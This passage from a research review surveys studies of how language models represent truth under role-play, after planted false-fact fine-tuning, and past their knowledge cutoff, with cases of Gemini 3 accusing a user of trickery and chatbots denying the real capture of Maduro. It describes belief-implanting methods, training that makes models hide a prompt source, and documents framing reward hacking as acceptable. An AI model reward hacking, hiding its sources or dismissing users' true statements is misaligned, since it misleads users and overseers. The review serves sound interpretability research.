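| What kind of system the model is | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

On the consciousness questions, the answer scored as correct was to deny having subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions are less open to that objection, and the model got every one of them wrong by the end. The probe showed little sign that the model inwardly disagreed with its own words.

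Several variations suggest that the role matters more than the information. A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed script. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung with each message, depending on which side was speaking. After the chakras conversation, the researchers added one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its earlier replies. This undid much, but not all, of the shift.

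Stories had far less effect than the conversations did. After a script in which Gemma wrote a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, its activations for related questions hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them somewhat more. So although models can represent a sentence as true within a novel, a clearly labelled story does little to change what they represent as true outside the story.

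Larger models may be more adaptable. The Gemma model with 12 billion weights flipped too, but the one with 4 billion changed little, perhaps because it follows long contexts less well. The effect of steering also depended on context. Steering that made the largest model more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions in an empty chat made it more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. This reversal did not occur with questions about consciousness.

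### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether a model that speaks as Charles Darwin starts to mark Darwin's mistakes as true. They used ten historical figures and five period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but would probably have convinced the person, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and compared them with 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both kinds are false, a marker for truth should stay low on both, while a marker for what Darwin would say should be higher on the era-believed ones.

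They fitted probes to Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements and put the scores on a common scale,

z = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

where s is the probe's score for a statement, and s_F and s_T are its average scores for false and true statements. A typical falsehood is at 0 and a typical truth at 1.

A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the person every time. The researchers also trained the model to adopt the persona in two ways. Persona fine-tuning used 300 answers in the person's voice. Character training started from a short description of the person's outlook, rewarded answers that fitted it over answers that didn't, and then trained the model on reflections in character. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects (an effect called emergent misalignment).

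Besides measuring activations, they tested whether the model would stand by a false claim they had put in its reply. In one test, they challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
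| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are not strictly comparable. For persona fine-tuning, the figure is how much era-believed statements shifted from the original model. For character training, it is how much more era-believed statements rose than era-false ones at layer 30. At that layer, the original model's probe was no better than chance on statements in chat format, so the layer 56 figure, +0.201, is more reliable. The figure for bad medical advice was measured on different falsehoods, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

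After persona fine-tuning, era-believed statements averaged 0.43, against 0.86 for truths that the person's era accepted. Training had raised the era-believed statements by only 0.05, so this superseded science must have started at about 0.38, more than a third of the way to "true", before the model adopted any persona. Role-play did slightly favor the person's own errors. On the original model's probe, era-believed statements rose relative to era-false ones for all 15 personas, under both prompting and persona fine-tuning, but they stayed on the false side.

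The models' responses to challenges fit this picture. When challenged on a true claim that was accepted in the character's era, persona-tuned models stood by it 64.9 percent of the time. For false claims that people believed in that era, the figure was only 14.2 percent, and for false claims that people then also rejected, it was close to zero. Models often withdrew a claim but kept speaking as the character. They were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak.

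Character training had a deeper effect. It also lowered the probe scores of modern truths that the era had rejected, and the model denied such truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did. The character-trained model defended false claims slightly more often than the misaligned model, whose activations had moved further. But the misaligned model's 56 percent rate of defending false claims covers 13 kinds of falsehood, including simple geography errors on which its probe scores had barely moved, so some of that behavior is probably a general refusal to back down.

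### Why Gemma flipped and Darwin didn't

Both studies describe their models as playing roles, but the truth probe's output changed with the role in one study and mostly stayed the same in the other. The studies' methods differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | A conversation about the disputed topic | A prompt, biographical facts, or training in the person's voice |
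| Statements | Questions on that topic, some about the model itself | Short claims about the world |
| Token | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | Last token of a statement in the user's message |
| Probe's training data | Answers to general questions, on ordinary and opposite days | True and false statements in plain text |
| Measure | Which of two answers scores higher | Distance moved from false to true |

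Some of Lampinen and colleagues' questions change meaning with the role the model is playing. "Do you experience qualia?" may be about Gemma at the start of the conversation and about a conscious character by the end, much as "it is raining" is about wherever the speaker is. A different verdict at the end would then not be a mistake about the original question. Other claims, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves," mean the same whether Darwin or a chatbot says them. Changes in meaning can't explain every flip, because the verdicts on chakras flipped too, and those questions also keep their meaning across roles.

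The tokens belong to claims by different speakers, which could explain the difference. A "Yes" in Gemma's reply follows many messages in which the model has apparently made the same claim, so its activation could reflect agreement with the character's earlier words, whereas a statement in the user's message is a claim for the model to assess. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they scored the statements in the model's own turn, which counts against this explanation.

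How the model gets its role may matter more. A prompt that describes Darwin gives his period, his style and the limits of his knowledge, but no argument for the aether. The fine-tuning answers for every persona were to the same 300 questions, such as whether people can truly change. The chakras conversation, by contrast, makes claims about chakras throughout, so it gives the model premises as well as a role. Schouten and colleagues showed that premises alone can shift a model's verdict.

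The probes leave some doubt about both studies' results. Lampinen and colleagues' probe still sorted general facts correctly after both conversations, so it hadn't failed entirely, but it might have stopped tracking truth for the topic under discussion. Sturgeon and colleagues' results for character training depend on which probe they use. At layer 56, a probe retrained on the new model gave the shift of +0.201, while the original model's probe gave only +0.04. Further checks suggested the difference came mostly from calibration.

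Lampinen and colleagues' result rules out a simple lie detector that accepts any reply a truth probe classifies as true, because the probe would have classified Gemma's errors about chakras as true. The partial recovery after one critical exchange suggests that the model still had the facts. Sturgeon and colleagues' result shows that a model can speak as someone without representing that person's errors as true. It doesn't show that the model would still represent those errors as false after a long argument in their favor. A direct comparison would present the same claim about chakras after the same conversation, once as the model's answer and once as a user's statement. If the probe classified the first as true and the second as false, the model would be representing what is true for its character separately from what is true of the world.

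### Anna's blue cup

In a very simple case, models can keep a character's belief separate from the fact. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked for the fact. Some models can also work out a belief that the text doesn't state. If Anna paints a cup blue, Ben repaints it red and Carol sees only Anna paint it, Carol should think the cup is blue. Three models with 7 billion weights reliably got this right, but three with 3 billion did not.

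To find where the separation happens, Steele and colleagues looked for a small part of the activations that would change the answer when copied from one run into another. One such part held the color. Copying it from a run with a red cup into a run with a blue cup changed the answer from "blue" to "red". But this part didn't mark the color as a belief or a fact, since changing it affected answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna.

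The label was in a different part, at the end of the question. When the researchers copied that part from a question about reality into a question about Anna, the model switched to the real color in the text about Anna, and the color from the other text did not carry over. They found the same arrangement in models from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

If role-play works in a similar way, the chakras conversation may have changed which of two stored answers was more prominent in Gemma's activations. That would explain how one exchange could undo much of the flip. This is a guess, because these experiments used fixed sentence patterns about other people's beliefs and did not have the model play a character.

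### What the user believes

Models are worse at acknowledging a false belief when it belongs to the user. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge, using a benchmark called KaBLE. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even when X is false, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, because the question is about what the speaker believes.

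The published study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), put 13,000 questions to 24 models. GPT-4o acknowledged that the user held a belief 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The models did much better with beliefs attributed to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X". On false beliefs, those released from May 2024 onwards scored 95 percent for other people and 62.6 percent for the user. According to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025), they verified true and false claims with about 91 percent accuracy, and when they failed to acknowledge a belief, they tended to correct the user instead.

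A later study suggests that these models can draw the distinction but answer the wrong question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, ran the same task on ten open-weight models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The reversal makes sense if a model answers whether the doubt is justified instead of whether the user has it.

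The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When models checked the claim against the facts in their reasoning, accuracy on false claims was 25.1 percent, compared with 75.8 percent when they didn't. Nguyen and Salim then varied the instructions. For expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2 percent. Nguyen and Salim also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the claim while it answered. Its accuracy on users' false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at judging the same claims false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. Most of the other models improved little or not at all with this change.

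These failures are the opposite of Gemma's in the chakras conversation, where what the speaker had said displaced the facts. Neither error has a remedy that suits every conversation. A doctor taking a history needs a record of what the patient believes, whether or not it is true, but Nguyen and Salim warn that telling a model not to fact-check could also suppress corrections that a misinformed user needs.

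## Does a model take the world of its training text for the real, present one?

A conversation can change whether a model treats a claim as true, but only until the conversation ends. Training text has a lasting effect, and a model often has nothing to check it against. If the text describes a world that never existed or has since changed, the model may treat that world as the real, present one. Researchers have tested this by planting false facts in models and by training models only on old books, and asking a chatbot about this morning's news is a similar test.

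### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims came in four grades of plausibility, and the first two refer to the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing.

| Grade | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
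| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues mainly used synthetic document fine-tuning. This method starts with several paragraphs describing a world where a claim is true, with supporting details and consequences. For the claim that traders unconsciously favor prices in Fibonacci ratios, the description included a made-up researcher, a hedge fund and an analysis of 14 million trades. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and writes and revises thousands of them. The team trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, mixed with 40,000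 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The researchers compared this with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a different answer about a subject, such as 450 °F instead of 350 °F for baking a cake.

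### Three tests of belief depth

Belief depth, as Slocum and colleagues define it, is how far a planted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measure it by three properties:

- **generality**, whether the model uses the fact in tasks that only indirectly involve it;
- **robustness**, whether the model keeps to the fact under scrutiny and argument;
- **internal representation**, whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

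Prompting and fine-tuning both did well on generality, except that egregious claims often failed to carry over into practical tasks. Direct editing did badly because it often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim and left the rest unchanged.

In the robustness tests, fine-tuned models held to planted claims more firmly than prompted models did. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights, with 59 percent against. In the planted version, the amendment passed by 52 to 48. When the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model gave the real result, while the fine-tuned model repeated the planted one. Fine-tuned models also kept most of their planted claims through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions.

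Extra reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical analysis before answering. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning at most about 10 percent of the time.

To test whether models internally represented the planted claims as true, they first trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions. They counted a claim as successfully planted if the probe classified the planted answer as true and the real answer as false. Prompting and fine-tuning both usually met this standard, except with egregious claims. But prompted models often gave up the same claims when challenged, so passing an ordinary truth probe is weak evidence of lasting belief.

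A stricter test looked for any direction that separated planted falsehoods from truths. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts. They trained probes on all but one of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed every claim about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events just before it. The model may still believe a falsehood that the probes caught, because the probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the generated documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages.

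### Cakes at 450 °F and gravity by the cube

Recipes usually call for baking cakes at about 350 °F. After fine-tuning on documents that gave 450 °F, a model used the higher figure to estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. When Qwen3-32B was given nearly 1,000 tokens to reason, its output described 350 °F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

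The fine-tuned model absorbed the claim about gravity less deeply. It used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

A likely explanation is that the two tasks draw on different amounts of the model's knowledge. Solving a problem takes one formula, and thousands of documents had taught the model to use the cube law. Looking for an error means comparing the cube law with what else the model has learned, and most human writing about orbits conflicts with that law.

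If gravity weakens with distance as 1/rⁿ, a planet on a circular orbit takes a time T to go round, where

T² ∝ rⁿ⁺¹

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth. Its year lasts 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years under the real law, n = 2, but would last 5.2², or about 27, under the cube law. Circular orbits would also be unstable, so a slight push would send a planet spiralling into the sun or away from it. The planted documents could explain away a few of these conflicts, but the original training text gives Jupiter's 12-year orbit in many places that the researchers didn't change.

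Much less depends on the temperature at which a cake bakes. If 450 °F were right, many recipes would be wrong, but ovens, flour and planets would be the same. A body of knowledge therefore resists a falsehood best when many other facts depend on the truth and the task involves some of them. Slocum and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that the probability the original model gave to a planted answer predicted fairly well how firmly that answer would take hold (R² near 0.6 on most of their measures). The wording of the request also mattered. Models found more errors when told that another model had written the text, but they still usually missed plausible false claims, so wording alone can't explain the result.

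A model trained on a false claim doesn't necessarily adjust its other beliefs to fit it. In an experiment described in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model with 3 billion weights changed its judgments of related claims in the expected direction, but it also changed its judgments of unrelated claims, which should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights mostly kept its judgments of unrelated claims but didn't always change its judgments of related ones much.

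### Documents from Makebelievistan

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version of the notice called each document "a fake document from Makebelievistan". People usually discount what they read in a document labelled as fake, but these notices weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. When the researchers asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognized that they were false.

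Replacing the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them all, also had no strong effect. This counts against the idea that a model weighs a claim by the reliability of its author, at least when every document about the claim agrees.

Next-word prediction helps explain why the labels failed. The text below the notice still contains the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, and training rewards the model for predicting that text. As with common myths, the model learns the claim because it is repeated, whether or not it is true. One kind of label did work. The researchers trained a model on chats that included an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model went back to the real facts. They suggest that this training had changed only how the model plays a role.

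### Belief or a very good performance

That result raises the possibility that ordinary fine-tuning also teaches the model to play a role. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post, argues that existing measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one playing someone who does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that fine-tuning on synthetic documents doesn't guarantee belief. Slocum and colleagues had already partly addressed this concern by telling an unmodified model to pretend to believe the claims. It matched the fine-tuned model on ordinary questions but gave up the claims much more readily when told to examine its own reasoning. It also dropped many of them when a wrong answer would have harmed someone, whereas the fine-tuned model usually did not.

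A later study, Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), looked for signs of disbelief in the activations of Qwen3-8B. It used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words they make the model more likely to produce. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words had meanings like "false" or "wrong" just after the model had read a statement in its prompt. The original model averaged 0.534 such words after false statements and 0.007 after true ones. Models fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.006 after that fact and 0.324 after other false facts. The planted fact therefore produced no more sign of disbelief than a true one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is playing a role and privately disbelieves what it says.

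Sutradhar and Roger also wanted one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in that field before each document, then tested it on new facts. On simple questions, the original model used the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9 percent of answers. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. In another test, a user twice told the model that it was wrong. The original model held on to the false fact in 0.6 percent of conversations, and a model trained this way did so in 47 percent. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the figure to 55 percent. That reward makes the behavior harder to interpret, because a model could learn to hide its source without believing the fact any more than before.

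Planting one fact in a model can also make it worse at telling what exists. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional. Some were real, some came from well-known fiction, and some the researchers had invented, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River. The table gives the average probability each model assigned to "real".

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Well-known fiction |
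|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.063 |
| Trained to believe facts in its prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The fine-tuned models still recognized Hogwarts as fictional, but they were far more likely to accept an unfamiliar name as real. This may be because their training documents treated unfamiliar experts and institutes as real throughout. If so, the models learned the planted fact and, more generally, that unfamiliar names in confident prose refer to real things.

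Views about conduct may be harder to instill in a model than facts. The 2026 paper *Shallow Beliefs* describes about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the task) as compatible with good behavior, because it helps developers find those flaws. Training on these documents was meant to let a model learn to reward hack without becoming harmful in other ways, but it did not prevent that harm.

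### Models whose text stops in 1913

Some researchers have trained models entirely on text from before a chosen date. Such a model should have no knowledge from after that date, unlike a modern chatbot told to speak as Darwin. This is useful for studying forecasts, because a modern model that seems to predict an event may have read about it. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about Polish models trained on pre-1918 text, the TiMaGPT series includes twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and the ChronoGPT series has a model for every year from 1999 to 2024.

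*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. To build it, Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913, mostly from books in Harvard's library, and removed later additions such as ownership stamps, catalog numbers and web addresses. Turning the model into an assistant could also have introduced modern text, because developers normally use answers written by modern people or chatbots. Luo and colleagues instead took every answer from a document of the period, using only that document's words and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

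To check whether the cutoff had held, they gathered 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how surprising a model found the description and year of each:

surprise = −log₂ P(description and year) / length in bytes

Surprisal measures how improbable a text is under a model. A 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, for example, has a surprisal of 1.5 bits per byte. For models trained on historical text, surprisal rose for descriptions of events after their training cutoffs, while for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, it stayed fairly flat across the whole period.

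A model can assign a low probability to a sentence without treating it as false. A model trained on text up to 1913 would assign a low probability to a sentence about a radar station partly because the word "radar" wasn't in its training text. Comparing it with a modern model shows that descriptions of later events aren't simply harder to predict, but doesn't separate the effect of new facts from that of new vocabulary. A better test would describe real and invented events of 1914 in the language of 1913 and check whether the model treated one kind as more credible.

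Luo and colleagues also tested several models on simple multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would get about a quarter right.

| Model | Latest training text | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.22 billion | 30.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% |
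| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% |

The historical models with later cutoffs are also larger, so we can't tell from the scores how much the extra years helped. Still, Talkie-1930 did better than GPT-2 XL, whose training text ran to 2019. Much of what schools teach about science was evidently in print by 1930, and a large enough model could learn it from text of that period.

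It is difficult to keep later text out of the training data of a model meant to know only the past. Talkie-1930 correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936, although he was not elected until 1932. An earlier version of TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

Even with a perfect cutoff, it can be unclear whether such a model's answer is wrong. If it completes "The German Emperor is" with "Wilhelm II", the answer was right in 1913 but is wrong today, when Germany has no emperor. "In 1913 the German Emperor was Wilhelm II" is still true. Whether the model has made a mistake depends on which time its "is" refers to, and the model's only information about that comes from text.

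### Why a model has no inner clock

Training fixes a current chatbot's weights, and its calculations don't measure the passage of time, so the same input produces the same probabilities in January as in June. Developers can put today's date in the model's instructions or give it a search tool. Otherwise, it has to guess the date from its training text.

In one of Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts, a version of Qwen3-8B guessed the current year and then stated its guess as fact. They had told the model that Apple was founded in 1995, then asked how old the company was "as of this year". In its reasoning, the model supposed that the year was 2023 and subtracted. Its final answer stated that Apple was 28 years old as of 2023. Qwen3's developers released it in 2025, so the guess was wrong by at least two years.

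Guesses like this tend to be too early, for two reasons. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so much of the text about the last months before the cutoff doesn't exist yet when the training data is collected. The data may also contain old copies of pages that people have since updated. Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by testing which monthly versions of Wikipedia articles models predicted best. The cutoffs they inferred often differed from the ones developers had stated. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a historical Chinese model, also describes this method.

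The second reason is that nearly every conversation takes place well after the cutoff. Suppose a developer releases a model nine months after its cutoff and people use it steadily for the next eighteen months. The average conversation then takes place eighteen months after the cutoff. A model with text up to the end of 2024 should, by default, guess that the date is around the middle of 2026, since a guess of 2024 would be wrong in every conversation.

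### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

On 17 November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, and it rejected the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that its training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy offered evidence, the model accused him of trying to trick it. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and said it was suffering from "temporal shock", according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

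The news reports all rest on Karpathy's account of one conversation, so they don't show how often this happened. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, by an AI newsletter writer, reports a similar case. The writer asked the released model to edit nonfiction about recent events, and according to the summary of its reasoning, the model treated the text as fiction set in 2025.

A missing date can't fully explain this, because Karpathy had supplied the date. Suppose a model starts out 90 percent sure that it is 2024 and gives 2025 a probability of only 10 percent. If it is 2025, a user who mentions the year will say so 95 percent of the time. If it is 2024, suppose that only 1 user in 100 will falsely claim that it is 2025. After the user says "2025", the probability that it really is 2025 becomes

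(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

One plain statement of the date should therefore be enough to convince the model. But if the model expects 30 percent of users to give a false date, the same calculation gives the stated date a probability of only 0.26. A model would keep rejecting the date only if it were extremely sure of the old year or expected a great deal of deception.

Post-training could teach a model to expect deception, since it may include invented scenarios with invented dates. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a model. Sutradhar and Roger point out that models can also notice when they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may treat the stated date as part of it. Nobody outside Google has shown which explanation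 is right.

### "That didn't happen"

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 (Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe, 2026, *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela*). Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, WIRED asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. It published their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*.

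| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Denied that the invasion or the capture had happened |
| Perplexity | Denied both and suggested that the user had seen misinformation |
| Claude | First said that it had no such information, then searched and answered correctly |
| Gemini | Confirmed the events and cited 15 sources |

ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen." The version WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, more than 15 months before the raid. Its training text could support the claim that no such event had happened before the cutoff, but not that none had happened since.

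The absence of an event from the training text is sometimes good evidence that it didn't happen. If US forces had captured Maduro in 2019, thousands of articles would have mentioned it, and a model whose training text included none of them could safely deny it. The same reasoning fails for a capture in January 2026, because training text from before then wouldn't mention it whether or not it happened. To use this reasoning, a model has to account for its training cutoff and the time that has passed since.

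Slocum and colleagues found a similar preference for the old state of affairs. Many of the claims they used about events after Llama's cutoff denied that something surprising had happened, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria. Even before fine-tuning, Llama's answers often matched the denial, because the real event was less likely given the evidence it had. It declined to answer about half of these questions on the grounds that they concerned events after its cutoff, which was the better response. After fine-tuning, it declined only about 20 percent of the time.

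### What search changed

Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT WIRED's question again. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. Their article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026) argues that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the knowledge cutoff alone can't explain the earlier answer. Searching takes time and computing power, and an automatic system decides which questions need it. On 3 January that system apparently treated a question about breaking news as one the model could answer from memory. Perplexity told WIRED that its own system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which can lead to an answer based on old data.

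The decision to search has the same weakness as the denials. A question about an event the model has never read about looks much like a question with a false premise, and the model can't tell the two apart from old text. Claude also denied the event in its first reply, but it limited the denial to what it knew up to January 2025 and then treated that date as a reason to search.

Search works because models rely heavily on the results. Slocum and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models made-up search results that described the real facts, and belief in the planted claims fell sharply, more than when they argued with the models or told them to scrutinize their beliefs. But for most kinds of claim, an unmodified model accepted a falsehood about as readily when search results supported it. A chatbot that searched on the morning of 3 January got the right answer because reporters had already published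 it, but it would probably have repeated a convincing hoax too.

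## Do images, bodies and experiments supply what text leaves out?

A web search gives a model more text, and the people who wrote it may all have made the same mistake. Cameras, robot arms and laboratory tests produce data that nobody has put into words. Images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference on the teleosemantic account, but they could still help a model's internal states match the world more closely, or expose errors repeated throughout the text.

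Writers leave out much of what their readers already know. A cookbook author tells the cook to crack an egg but rarely says how hard to tap it, because anyone who has handled an egg knows.

### Rating 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, measured how much of this knowledge models pick up anyway. They used two published collections of word ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people, which share 4,442 English words. The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is, did not concern a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or the torso.

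Xu and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate the words four times each. When a model replied that it had no body, they asked instead how much humans experience the thing. The test therefore measures what a model has learned about human experience.

GPT-4 ranked the words by pleasantness in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that it did.

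| Kind of dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensory (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They also compared which words each set of ratings placed close together. "Pasta", for example, should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses". The OpenAI models matched people slightly less well on the senses than on the first seven dimensions, and far less well on movement. The Google models' match was about equally weak on the senses and movement, so the especially large gap for movement may not hold across models. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often, or that knowing about movements depends more on having a body.

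To estimate the effect of images, they treated GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on text and images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on the dimensions that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy a thing is to picture. The strength of that correlation accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in these gains, and for 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

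These comparisons can't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore close some of the gap that they attribute to images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that images help, because models with vision did no better than their text-only counterparts at distinguishing sensory contrasts, and some did worse. The best overall accuracy, 72 percent, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018.

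### Marigolds, bats and bananas

People blind from birth are the closest human comparison for a text-only model that answers questions about color, because they can't perceive color by touch or hearing. Blind adults still learn about color from conversation. They know, for instance, that orange is similar to red and unlike blue. The philosopher John Locke underestimated this kind of learning when he thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture.

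In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and color. They also scored how consistently sighted people used the same few words to describe their groups.

| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
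|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people less about animals' color than about their shape or skin texture, even though color is the easiest of the three to put into words. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about color. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for example that a bat has a mammal's skin and a bird's shape. Such inferences work badly for color, since a polar bear is the same color as a swan but a different color from a grizzly bear.

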